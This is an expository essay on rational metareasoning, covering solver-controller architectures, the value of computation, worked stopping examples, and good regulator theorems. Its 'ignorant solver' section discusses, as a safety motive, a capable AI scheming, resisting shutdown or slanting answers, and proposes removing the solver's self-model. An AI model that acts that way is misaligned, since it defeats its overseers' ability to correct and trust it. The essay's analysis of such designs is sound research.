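# Rational metareasoning and whether an external controller removes or relocates the self-model

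## Reasoning about reasoning, and the proposal to move it outside the solver

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. A student does it when wondering whether to go over a proof again, and a program does it when it works out whether another second of search would be worthwhile. Rational metareasoning, a field within both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, treats each step of thinking as an action that has a benefit but takes time, and studies how a system with limited time should choose among such steps. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out its principles around 1990.

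Whatever chooses the reasoning steps needs some information about which methods suit which problems, how long they usually take, and when they tend to stall. In a person or a self-contained program, this is information the system has about itself. Some people who work on AI safety would prefer powerful systems to have as little of that as possible. One proposal tries to meet both needs by putting the information in a separate controller and leaving the part that solves problems without information about itself.

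### A chess program and its clock

A chess program in a timed game has to find a good move and decide when to stop looking for a better one. It looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, then repeats the search one step deeper, so at any moment it has a current best move and a score. Deciding when to stop is a separate problem because using more time on this move leaves less for later ones.

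In Crafty, an open-source chess program, a routine named TimeCheck determines whether the search stops or continues. According to the comments in Debian's *time.c*, the file that contains the routine, it checks whether the search has used up the time limit for the move, whether the score has dropped too low, and whether a move that looked "easy" at first is still the best one. These checks use a few by-products of the search and don't require the positions of the pieces.

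The *solver*, here the search, is the part of a system that works on the problem itself. The *controller*, here TimeCheck, decides which computations the solver runs and when it stops. A *monitoring signal* is information passed from the solver to the controller, such as the falling score. A *control signal* passes the other way, such as the order to stop. The solver works at the *object level* and the controller at the *meta-level*. The level of a piece of reasoning depends on what it is about, not how clever it is. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to count the volleyball courts in a city. Deciding to identify the city first, then list the courts, then count them is meta-level reasoning, while listing and counting them is object-level reasoning.

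A controller can act before the solver starts, while it runs, or both. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which tests time-management strategies in Go and several other games, distinguishes those that fix a search's time in advance from those that lengthen or shorten a search already under way. Only the second kind needs a monitoring signal from the running search. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has used a rule of this kind. According to the developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Simplify time management a bit*, the program may spend less time on a move once the search has proposed the same one for ten iterations.

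Rules like that one depend on how a particular solver behaves. In 2020 Stockfish gained a neural network for scoring positions, and the scores became steadier. In a note from that September, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020), a developer reasoned that the clock routine's responses to falling scores and to changes of best move might therefore need adjusting, and doubled the effect of a change of best move when the routine grants extra time. The clock routine contained only numbers and no description of the search, but the developer still altered those numbers because the search had changed.

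### Nelson and Narens on human memory

Psychologists had already described the same arrangement in people. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) based their theory of how people manage their own learning and recall on three principles. First, mental processes divide into two or more levels, in the simplest case a meta-level and an object-level. Second, the meta-level contains a "dynamic model" of the object-level, such as a mental simulation. Third, two relations connect the levels, monitoring and control, which are defined by the direction in which information flows.

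They compare control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening to it. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues or ends a process at the object-level. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about what is happening at the other end, so a system that controls also needs monitoring as a separate component.

The relation is one-way because the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens illustrate what this excludes with deliberately defective arrangements. A spy who can watch a system but cannot affect it has monitoring without control. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information as equals, so neither is "meta" to the other. Nelson and Narens offer no argument of their own that the meta-level must contain a model, and instead cite a 1970 demonstration by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby.

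Nelson and Narens's account of a student preparing for an exam shows most clearly what such a model contains. The student sets a target, called the norm of study, for how well each item must be learned, and keeps judging their progress while studying. They move on once they judge that they have reached the target. Until then, they allot more time and pick a strategy from a mental library, which records an estimate of how fast each strategy works on each kind of item. That library is a *performance model*, a representation of what a solver's computations are likely to yield, and it could fit in a small table.

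People's judgments of their own learning can also be badly wrong. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get all of the items right on a later test. They then recalled 49 percent of the items. Nelson and Narens suspect that people sometimes judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, and so overestimate how well they will remember it later. Preliminary results suggested that judgments made after a short delay were more accurate. Because of findings like these, Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, much as a specialist in optics might study the distortions of a telescope. They consider even false reports important, because students act on what they believe about their own learning.

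This framework does not require a machine's meta-level to be conscious. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) argue in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* that "metacognition", when applied to AI, should mean a capacity to monitor and regulate one's own activity, with no implication of subjective awareness.

### Cox and Raja on machines

In *Metareasoning*, a short manifesto for AI researchers, Cox and Raja (2008) add a *ground level*, where an agent acts in its environment, beneath the object level and the meta-level. Reasoning at the object level selects those actions, and metareasoning at the meta-level selects and regulates the reasoning. The agent thus perceives and controls its own thinking in roughly the way it perceives and acts on the world.

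The basic decision is whether to act or keep thinking. A planner that improves its plan step by step always has a current best plan, and its controller weighs the expected gain from further planning against the loss from delay. The difference between them is the *value of computation*. Cox and Raja note that a controller can make this choice without perceiving the outside world.

In their account, monitoring ranges from simple statistics to a full record of the solver's work. In the simplest case, a controller keeps statistics on how its earlier choices turned out. A much more detailed case is Meta-AQUA, a program by Cox and Ashwin Ram that reads stories and tries to explain odd events in them. Meta-AQUA records its own chain of decisions. When an explanation fails, a learning component uses the record to work out why the reasoning failed and sets goals for what the program should learn next.

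Cox and Raja then treat "models of self" as a separate topic. They write that, at the meta-level, an agent "must have a model of itself" that covers its physical and mental capacities, its strengths and weaknesses, and its relationships with other agents. In one example, a soccer-playing agent might conclude that it is good at planning but getting weak at passing, and so aspire to become a coach. *Metareasoning*, the book they later edited around the manifesto, devotes one part to such models, including a chapter in which a robot's task is to recognise itself in a mirror.

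This is a much larger demand than Nelson and Narens make. Their student needs to know how quickly a method of study works on hard words, while the soccer player needs to know that it has a body, a team and a career. Both kinds of knowledge fit the usual meaning of *self-model*, a system's representation of its own processing or situation that it uses to guide what it does. But the manifesto does little to show that an agent that needs the first kind must also have the second. Cox and Raja concede that few researchers had tried to build anything like the full version.

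### One module or two

The object level and the meta-level can share one model or be split between two. *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) describes a single language model whose output alternates between passages that work on the task (the object level) and passages that assess and redirect that work (the meta-level). *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies Nelson and Narens's scheme to language models by keeping the main reasoning model at the object level and adding a second model as the meta-level. The second model estimates how hard the problem is, picks a strategy, and checks the reasoning for errors at intervals.

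*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further in keeping the controller out of problem-solving. The solver is an existing reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. It pauses at paragraph breaks, and a small controller reads the problem and everything written so far, then picks one of four instructions: continue, think faster, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and answer. The controller supplies no part of the solution. Wen and colleagues trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers and giving a bonus for brevity only among the correct ones, so stopping the solver early with a wrong answer earned no reward.

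On the 7-billion-parameter model it was trained with, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and made the reasoning 53.3 percent shorter. It also worked on models it had never steered. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose by 2.9 points and length fell by about half. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the reasoning was 45.6 percent shorter, but average accuracy across four benchmarks barely changed, at 62.1 percent with the controller and 62.3 percent without it. A fair amount of what the controller had learned about how reasoning models behave was therefore not specific to one solver.

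Separation seems to help on longer jobs as well. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two agents with the same models, workers and budget. One directs its work from the accumulated message history, the other from a compact summary that a separate meta-level process maintains. The agent with the separate process did better in every matched setting, and its lead grew with the budget. These results give engineers a reason other than safety to build external controllers.

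### The ignorant solver

The safety motive is to prevent scheming. A capable AI system might resist being switched off because it foresees that this would end its plans, or slant its answers because it foresees what readers will do with them. Both behaviours seem to require the system to represent itself as something that exists in the world and affects it. On this view, a solver built without that representation could still know a great deal about medicine or engineering, but would have nothing to scheme on behalf of. Steven Byrnes proposed a question-answering system along these lines in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). Ji and colleagues instead want AI systems to govern themselves by monitoring their own activity better, which requires more self-knowledge.

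But a solver with no information about its own processing cannot tell that it is going in circles, or that one part of a problem deserves more effort than another. Byrnes touches on this in a footnote, suggesting that programmers might have to hand-build a mechanism to direct the system's "attention". Elsewhere in the post, he suggests marking some variables as part of the system's model of the world and others as self-knowledge, and preventing the two from mixing.

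Together, those suggestions give the design at issue. The solver receives a problem and works on it using its knowledge of the world. It keeps no record of how well it usually does or of being steered. A controller receives the solver's partial results, compares them with a performance model, and sends back an instruction to continue, change method or stop. The solver carries out the instruction without any account of why it was sent.

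A chess search controlled by a clock routine already fits this description, since the search contains no representation of itself. The language-model systems fit only half of it. They have the external controller, but Wen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues aimed for accuracy and efficiency, and neither group tried to keep information about the solver from reaching it. Their control signals also carry much more than an order to stop. *MetaCtrl* stops the solver by adding a short text to its input saying that its reasoning so far is sufficient. *Meta-R1* inserts advice describing the solver's particular mistake, and its standing instructions explain beforehand what such advice is. Both systems therefore give the solver some of what the controller has worked out about it. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to restrict what a control signal can carry.

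It is unclear whether this design removes the self-model or only moves it. The question hardly arises for Nelson and Narens's student, whose two levels are in the same head, so a model of the object-level is plainly a model of part of oneself. Once that model is in a separate module, one could argue that nothing in the system models itself any longer, because the solver has no model and the controller's model is of something else. One could equally argue that the system as a whole contains exactly the same knowledge as before.

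Whether moving the self-model makes anything safer is a separate question. The component that would misuse the self-model might be unable to reach it in its new location, and a solver might be part of a dangerous machine even if it has no self-model. By 2021 Byrnes had come to think of a predictive world-model as one "gear" in a larger system that plans and acts. He wrote in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that proving the gear harmless would be an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is harmless.

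## How the value of a computation is defined and calculated

A controller that only sends orders to continue, change method or stop still has to choose among them, so it needs a way to assign a value to a step of thinking. This is difficult because thinking by itself changes nothing in the world. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a tournament chess player who leans towards moving the c-pawn but isn't sure. The player could move now, look harder at the pawn move, look at a bishop move that seems second best, or search for moves not yet considered. Every option except moving now uses clock time, which is wasted unless the player ends up making a better move.

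Suppose the pawn move scores 0.4 and the bishop move 0.2. A deeper look at the pawn move will change its score to either 0.5 or 0.3, with equal probability. Both are higher than the bishop move's score, so the player would play the pawn move either way and gain nothing from the new information. A deeper look at the bishop move will change its score to either 0.7 or −0.3, also with equal probability. The player would switch to the bishop move only if its score rose to 0.7, for a gain of 0.3, so the average gain is 0.15. If the time each look takes is worth 0.05, looking at the bishop move has a net value of 0.1 and looking at the pawn move has a net value of −0.05.

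### From the value of information to the value of thinking

The calculation comes from economics. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out that someone facing an uncertain choice should pay for information according to how much it is expected to improve the choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits J. E. Matheson with noticing in 1968 that the same reasoning applies to analysis and computation, where the information comes from one's own thinking. Also in 1968, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. He called behaviour that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning "Type II rationality".

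Eric Horvitz brought the idea to medical software. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, dating from 1987) divides the total value of running a reasoning method into two components. One is the value of knowing more about the problem, such as a patient's likely disease. The other reflects the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, which include the delay and, for example, a physician's difficulty in following how the program reached its advice.

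Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned this into a formula for the expected value of computation:

EVC = Σ p(v′ | r′) · u(v′, r′) − u(v, r)

Here *v* is the quality of the result so far and *r* is the resources already spent, while *v′* and *r′* are the same quantities after more computing. The function *u* gives the overall utility of getting a result of that quality using that amount of resources. Nobody knows in advance how good the later result will be, so the formula averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability *p*.

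Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure and need a mechanical ventilator at once, or she may be in only mild distress, in which case a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold. A program estimates this probability from her symptoms and can keep refining the estimate, but if she is in failure, every delay makes ventilation less useful. Further refinement is worthwhile only if it might move the estimate across the threshold. If every plausible final estimate lies on the same side, the program should stop, even if the probability is still quite uncertain.

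### Russell and Wefald's definition

Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the utility of the situation after running it, minus the utility of acting now. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the formula as

V(S) = U([S]) − U([α])

where *S* is the computation, α is the action that currently looks best, and square brackets mean "the situation that results from". If the agent acts straight after *S*, then U([S]) is the utility of taking whichever action looks best by then, at that later moment.

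Under two simplifying assumptions, the value splits into a benefit and a cost. The cost of computing must not depend on which action follows, and it must depend only on how long the computation takes. Then

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

where Δ(S) is how much better the new choice is than the old one, ignoring the delay, and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time. The split suits a chess clock fairly well. It suits the intensive-care patient less well, because there the delay does harm only if she turns out to need the ventilator.

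Under this definition, the ideal controller repeatedly runs the available computation with the highest value until none has a positive value. The agent then takes the action that looks best.

There are two obstacles to doing this in practice. One is that the agent doesn't know the true utilities of its actions, since otherwise it would have no need to think. Russell and Wefald therefore work with estimates, and treat the estimate that a computation will produce as a random quantity. For a computation about some action other than the current favourite, the expected benefit is

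E[Δ] = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α

where α now stands for the estimated value of the current favourite and *p(x)* is the probability density of the other action's new estimate. The formula counts only the outcomes in which the other action overtakes the favourite, and weights each by the size of its lead. The bishop calculation above is the same sum with two possible outcomes.

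The other obstacle is that most computations are partial. The first half of a proof may not change the agent's choice but still be worth doing because of what the second half might show. Valuing such a step properly requires averaging over all the ways the thinking might continue, which soon becomes unmanageable. Russell and Wefald avoid this with the *single-step assumption*, valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

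Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that this assumption is "untenable in general" but still used it. Their Othello program, MGSS*, chose its search steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the advantage came from the choice of what to search.

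*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a follow-up originally from 1990, measured the saving with an improved program, MGSS2. MGSS* had examined all the replies to a position in a single step, but MGSS2 examined them one at a time, so it could abandon a position as soon as nothing further there could change the choice of move. Against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, MGSS2 won six games of eight while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Against a search two moves deep, each program won eight games, and MGSS2 examined about a fifth as many positions. Eight or sixteen games are too few to rank the players with confidence, but a sixty-fold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be luck. These counts leave out the computation needed to choose which positions to examine.

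### Thinking as a series of decisions

To find out what the single-step assumption gives up, we need to describe the whole problem, in which a computation can be worth running for what it makes possible later. Hay and colleagues do this by treating thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices under uncertainty.

The *state* is the list of results from the computations run so far, which starts out empty. In each state, the controller can run another computation or stop. Running one costs a fixed amount *c* and adds its result to the list, with a probability that depends on the results already there. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of whichever real action looks best given the list. The value of a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every state, is then

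E[best estimate on stopping − c × number of computations]

Hay and colleagues define the *myopic policy* within this process. In each state, it compares stopping now with running exactly one more computation and then stopping, and chooses the better option. The policy makes the same single-step assumption as Russell and Wefald.

### One known option and one unknown

In Hay and colleagues' simplest model, which can be worked through by hand, an agent must choose between two options. One is worth exactly 0.5. The other is worth its success rate, which is unknown, and the agent starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The agent can simulate the unknown option as often as it likes, and each simulation succeeds with probability equal to the option's true success rate. In this example, each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's final payoff.

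After *s* successes and *f* failures, the best estimate of the unknown rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is also the probability that the next simulation will succeed. The agent can always choose the known option, so the value of stopping is at least 1/2.

| Results so far | Estimate for the unknown option | Payoff from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 success | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 failure | 1/3 | 1/2 |
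| 2 successes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The first simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success raises the value of stopping to 2/3, and failure leaves it at 1/2. The average is 7/12, which is 1/12 more than the value of stopping at the outset. Subtracting the simulation's cost gives it a net value of 1/12 − 0.005, or about 0.078. This is positive, so the myopic policy runs the simulation.

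If the simulation succeeds, the unknown option looks better, with an estimated payoff of 2/3. Another success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, equal to the known option's. The average payoff after one more simulation is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is still 2/3. No single result can give the agent a reason to switch, so the myopic calculation values another simulation at −0.005, and the policy stops.

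That is a mistake, because the agent would do better to simulate again and, only if that simulation fails, once more. The second simulation fails with probability 1/3, leaving both options worth 1/2. The third is equally likely to raise the unknown option to 3/5 or lower it to 2/5, in which case the agent takes the known option. The expected value is therefore the average of 3/5 and 1/2, or 0.55, which is a gain of 1/20. The plan reaches the third simulation only a third of the time, so its expected gain is 1/60. It runs 4/3 simulations on average, at 0.005 each, so its expected cost is 1/150. The net gain is 0.01.

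The same thing happens if the first simulation fails. One success would only bring the unknown option back level, so the myopic policy stops there too. After the first simulation, it would stop at any positive cost, however small, because the expected benefit of a single further simulation is exactly zero.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy would run another computation, the best possible policy would too. The myopic policy can stop too early, as the example shows, but never too late. If it would stop in the current state and in every state reachable from it, then stopping is optimal. This condition isn't met after one success, because the state with one success and one failure is reachable, and the myopic policy would continue there.

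### How long the best policy can run

Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the amount each computation subtracts from the agent's utility. The value of perfect information is what the agent would expect to gain from learning the truth, and thinking can't gain more than that on average. Because the agent could stop immediately and lose nothing, the best policy's expected gain from thinking must be at least *c* times the expected number of computations. In the example, an agent that knew the unknown rate exactly would average 0.625, which is 0.125 more than 0.5. Since *c* is 0.005, the best policy runs at most 0.125/0.005 = 25 simulations on average.

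Hay and colleagues also prove a hard cap on the number of simulations in any run of this model. An average of 25 alone would allow occasional runs of thousands. After *n* simulations, one more can improve the expected payoff by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), where λ is the value of the known option. With λ at 0.5 and *n* at 47, this limit is 0.005, exactly the cost of a simulation. The limit falls as *n* grows, so the myopic policy stops in every state from then on. This means the best policy stops too, and never runs more than 47 simulations. There are only 1,176 combinations of successes and failures up to that total, so a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards through them.

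Not every problem has such a cap. Suppose the agent knows that the success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Then its beliefs about the rate depend only on the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures. After ten of each, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again. The best policy stops eventually with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough, because the next two results can always cancel out. In an unlucky run, the total cost of simulating can exceed what the decision was worth. Continuing can still be rational because the agent cannot recover the earlier costs whatever it does next.

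The value of a computation also depends on what else the agent could choose. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the true value of either lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If the only other option is worth 0, examining A first improves on stopping by 0.05, while examining B first improves on it by only 0.0125. If the other option is worth 1, examining B first is better, with a gain of 0.2 compared with 0.1375 for A, even though A and B themselves are unchanged. A controller therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and always run the one with the highest.

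### Better approximations

Working backwards through every state is possible with one unknown option but quickly becomes impractical as options are added. Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the *blinkered* policy, which looks ahead over any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. This splits a problem with 25 unknown options into 25 small problems like the one above. The example above has only one unknown option, so the blinkered policy is the best one there. In tests with 25 options, it did clearly better than every other rule they tried, while the myopic policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

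The blinkered policy requires each computation to inform the agent about only one option, but in planning a computation often informs it about several, since two routes may share a road. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) instead learn an approximation from practice. The benefit of further thinking, if done well, lies between the benefit of one more computation and the value of perfect information, both of which are fairly easy to compute. After one success in the worked example, these are 0 and 1/24. The method takes a weighted average of these two quantities and a third, the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that the computation concerns, and subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. It tries different weights on many simulated problems and keeps those that yield the most reward.

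On choices among two to five unknown options, the learned rule scored 0.6535, compared with 0.6596 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for the myopic one. The blinkered policy scored 0.6559, so learning offered no advantage over it on these problems. The learned rule did better than both the blinkered and myopic policies on planning problems, where it earned 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic policy.

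In a separate test, where the only decision was when to stop, Callaway and colleagues checked which mixture best matched the true value of computation. When each step of thinking carried a large penalty, the myopic calculation alone matched best. When the penalty was small, perfect information got most of the weight. The first result makes sense because an agent that can take only one more step loses nothing by ignoring the steps after it. It may also help explain how a program built on an assumption its designers called untenable could play Othello so well, though Callaway and colleagues didn't test that directly.

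Hay and colleagues also tested their ideas in the game of Go, against UCT, a widely used rule for deciding which lines of play to simulate. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, where every pull costs or earns real money, so it tends to avoid moves that look poor. But a simulated loss only takes time, and it may show that a tempting move is bad. Hay and colleagues used an estimate of the value of information to choose which first move to simulate, left the rest of the search to UCT, and carried unused simulations over to later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, this version won 64 percent of its games against plain UCT. Here the cost *c* was the value of one extra simulation later in the game. They didn't know how to calculate it accurately, so they found a workable figure by trial and error.

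Sezener points out that methods like this one still treat the value of a first move as fixed. In a long game, a move's value depends on how well the player will follow it up, which depends on how much more thinking the player will do. A player short of time may be right to avoid a complicated position that would be excellent with another hour on the clock. Sezener defines one value for an agent that will do no more thinking and another for an agent that can think without limit, and measures a computation by how much it is expected to raise one or the other. Most real agents fall between these extremes. Search programs built on these measures matched or beat the best alternatives in two test problems, one of them peg solitaire.

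The LessWrong post *How Should LLM Agents Spend Their Test Time Compute* describes a training method that applies the same idea to language models. The method rewards extra reasoning only when it improves expected accuracy enough to justify its length. Models trained this way wrote roughly 20 to 37 percent less text while performing about as well.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these formulas contain a term for how the solver's computations are likely to turn out. In Horvitz and colleagues' formula, it is *p(v′ | r′)*, the probability of getting a result of a given quality from a given amount of resources. In Russell and Wefald's, it is *p(x)*, the distribution of the new estimate. In the worked example, it is the fraction (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), treated as the chance that the next simulation succeeds. The other terms describe the agent's preferences and the penalty for taking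 time, and one could write them down without knowing anything about the solver.

Researchers have obtained the term in different ways. Russell reports that for MGSS*, it came from statistics on how much Othello scores tended to change when the program looked one move further ahead. Horvitz and colleagues used partial descriptions of how their medical program's estimates narrowed over time, and noted that a system could learn and refine such descriptions with experience. Callaway and colleagues assumed that the controller has an exact model of the computations it chooses among, and listed this assumption as a limitation of their method.

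An error in this term can make a worthless computation appear worthwhile. If the simulator in the worked example were broken and returned successes and failures at random, whatever the option's true rate, the formula would still give the first simulation a value of 0.078, because it treats the results as informative about the option. The simulation's true value would be −0.005, and nothing in the problem the solver is working on would reveal the difference.

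## Whether a controller needs a model of the solver

Russell and Wefald's method assumes that a model of the solver is available. They wrote in 1989 that one can compute the value of a search step directly "from a model of the base-level problem-solver".

A controller that mistakes the broken simulator for a working one can lose much more than the 0.005 it wastes on the first simulation. The broken simulator's random results tend to keep successes and failures roughly level, which is when the best policy for a working simulator keeps going longest. That policy never runs more than 47 simulations, so it can waste up to 0.235 on a decision between two options worth 0.5 each. A controller that mistakes a working simulator for a broken one does worse at the outset, because it never runs the simulator and so gives up at least 0.078 to save 0.005.

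Accurate information about the solver is useful, but it is less clear whether the controller itself has to contain that information, and in how much detail.

### From a stopping rule to a model of the mechanism

The simplest controller has only a fixed stopping rule, such as "search for two seconds". Someone may have run many tests to choose the time limit, but once the run starts, the limit doesn't change with the solver's progress. This works well enough when all runs go similarly.

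A *performance profile* is a more detailed model of the solver. In its simplest form, it is a curve of solution quality against running time. Researchers developed profiles for *anytime algorithms*, which have a usable solution whenever a controller interrupts them and tend to improve it the longer they run. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company planning delivery routes in three cities. Each city's profile shows how much money the company will save for a given amount of time spent improving the routes there, and the company must divide its time among the cities. This problem is computationally hard even if the profiles are perfectly accurate, so a controller with a good model of the solver may still be unable to use it well.

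A single curve also doesn't show how much runs differ. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving*, by Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein, describes a controller that allows for this variation by checking on the algorithm as it runs. It needs a profile that gives the probability of each possible later quality, given the current quality. Suppose a route planner has found a route of quality 0.70 after three seconds. In past runs that reached this point, another second raised the quality to 0.80 half the time and otherwise changed nothing, so the expected gain is 0.05. If each second of delay reduces the route's value by 0.03, running for one more second has an expected net benefit of 0.02. If the route had already reached 0.90, with an even chance of reaching 0.92, the expected gain would be only 0.01, which is less than the loss from the delay.

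Profiles can include more than quality and time. Larson and Sandholm tested *performance profile trees*, which can condition a prediction on several features of the solution, and found that they led to significantly better stopping decisions than established methods. The profiles in *Stop! Planner Time* also use the problem's difficulty and the state of the planner's internal parameters. They predict the current solution's quality as well, which is useful when the controller can't measure it.

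A profile describes the solver as a single process that either runs or stops. To choose whether to examine the pawn move or the bishop move, a controller needs a model of what each computation is likely to do. Russell and Wefald's *p(x)*, the distribution of an action's new estimate, is such a model.

The most detailed option is a model of the solver's mechanism, meaning how it produces its results. A controller with this model would detect the broken simulator before running it, whereas a controller with only a profile would first need to see many problems in which simulating never improved the final choice. The Stockfish developer who adjusted the clock routine to suit a new neural network used some knowledge of mechanism.

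Even the simplest of these models is a model of the solver. In a chapter of *Do the Right Thing* that Furcy (1999) summarises, Russell and Wefald conclude that meta-level knowledge is knowledge of how the object-level procedure operates, not a separate kind.

### The good regulator theorem

Nelson and Narens held that the meta-level must contain a model of the object-level, and cited Conant and Ashby (1970) as having shown this. That paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, became a slogan in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, but the paper's theorem is narrower than the slogan.

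It concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome. *S* is the set of events in the system, *R* the set of actions the regulator can take, and *Z* the set of outcomes. A fixed function ψ gives the outcome of each combination of event and action. The events have a fixed probability distribution *p(S)*. A regulator is a rule *p(R | S)* that gives the probability of each action in response to each event. It counts as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

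H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that every optimal regulator produces the same distribution of outcomes.

According to the theorem, a mapping *h* from *S* to *R* relates the system's events to the actions of the simplest optimal regulator, which means the regulator always responds to the same event with the same action.

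To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to one event with action *r₁* and sometimes with *r₂*, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcome distribution more uneven and lower its entropy. But the regulator is optimal, so that entropy can't go lower. All the actions it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without affecting the entropy, which leaves a mapping from events to actions.

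Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other, "unnecessarily complex" regulators may do equally well without being models. A bigger difficulty is that their definition of a model requires very little. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same action to every event. For example, a controller that always stops the solver before it begins always produces the same outcome, no answer, so the entropy is zero and the controller is optimal. Its action is trivially a function of the solver's state, so it is also a model of the solver.

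The proof also gives the regulator the system's state as input, as John Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that simply copied its input to its output would therefore count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Even with this problem fixed, the theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then acts on it. It may not work this way internally. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Nelson and Narens's claim about the meta-level, though they may still be right.

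### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth's main repair adds a limit on memory. The regulator receives some data about the system and has to decide what to keep. Later it receives more information, which determines what problem it faces, and only then does it act. Wentworth proves that what it keeps must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the early data, under four conditions:

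- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in more than one batch, so it has to store some.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can pose a wide enough range of problems that any difference in the probabilities would matter for at least one of them.

The two-option example shows that what a controller must store depends on the range of problems it will face. After two successes and two failures, the estimate for the unknown option is 1/2, just as it was before any simulations. A controller that only has to choose an option could store that one number. But suppose it must also decide whether to simulate again, and the amount each further simulation subtracts from the payoff is set later. With no results yet, another simulation improves the expected payoff by 1/12, or about 0.083. After two successes and two failures, the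 improvement is only 1/28, or about 0.036. If each simulation subtracts 0.05, the controller should simulate in the first case and stop in the second. To decide correctly whatever the amount, it has to store the number of results as well as the estimate.

A chess clock routine makes only one kind of decision, under fixed rules, so Wentworth's result doesn't require it to store a detailed model of the search.

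*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and proves a result that holds much more widely. It calls an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment have some set of joint states, all within acceptable limits, that they never leave once they are in it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees is an example. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as its sensors receive new input.

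This covers any controller that reliably keeps a solver within limits, at least where both are deterministic and run in discrete steps. But an observer attributes the model to the controller, and another observer might attribute a different one. The model may also be trivial. If a solver always finishes on time by itself, a controller that does nothing is a good regulator, and its only "belief" is that the solver is in a state from which it will finish on time. Virgo and colleagues explain in this way why simple robots can do their tasks with no apparent model.

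### What a general agent must contain

Richens and colleagues apply a stricter test by asking whether someone could recover accurate predictions about the environment from the agent's choices alone. They prove that this is possible for an agent that can take on many goals, including long sequences of sub-goals.

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a machine works with some fixed probability each time the agent presses its button. The agent can aim for the machine to work either at most 20 times in the next 50 presses or more than 20 times, and its first action commits it to one goal or the other. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the choice is repeated with 21, 22 and so on, the agent switches goals at some number, and dividing that number by 50 gives roughly the machine's true probability of working.

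The general result puts a limit on the error of this estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

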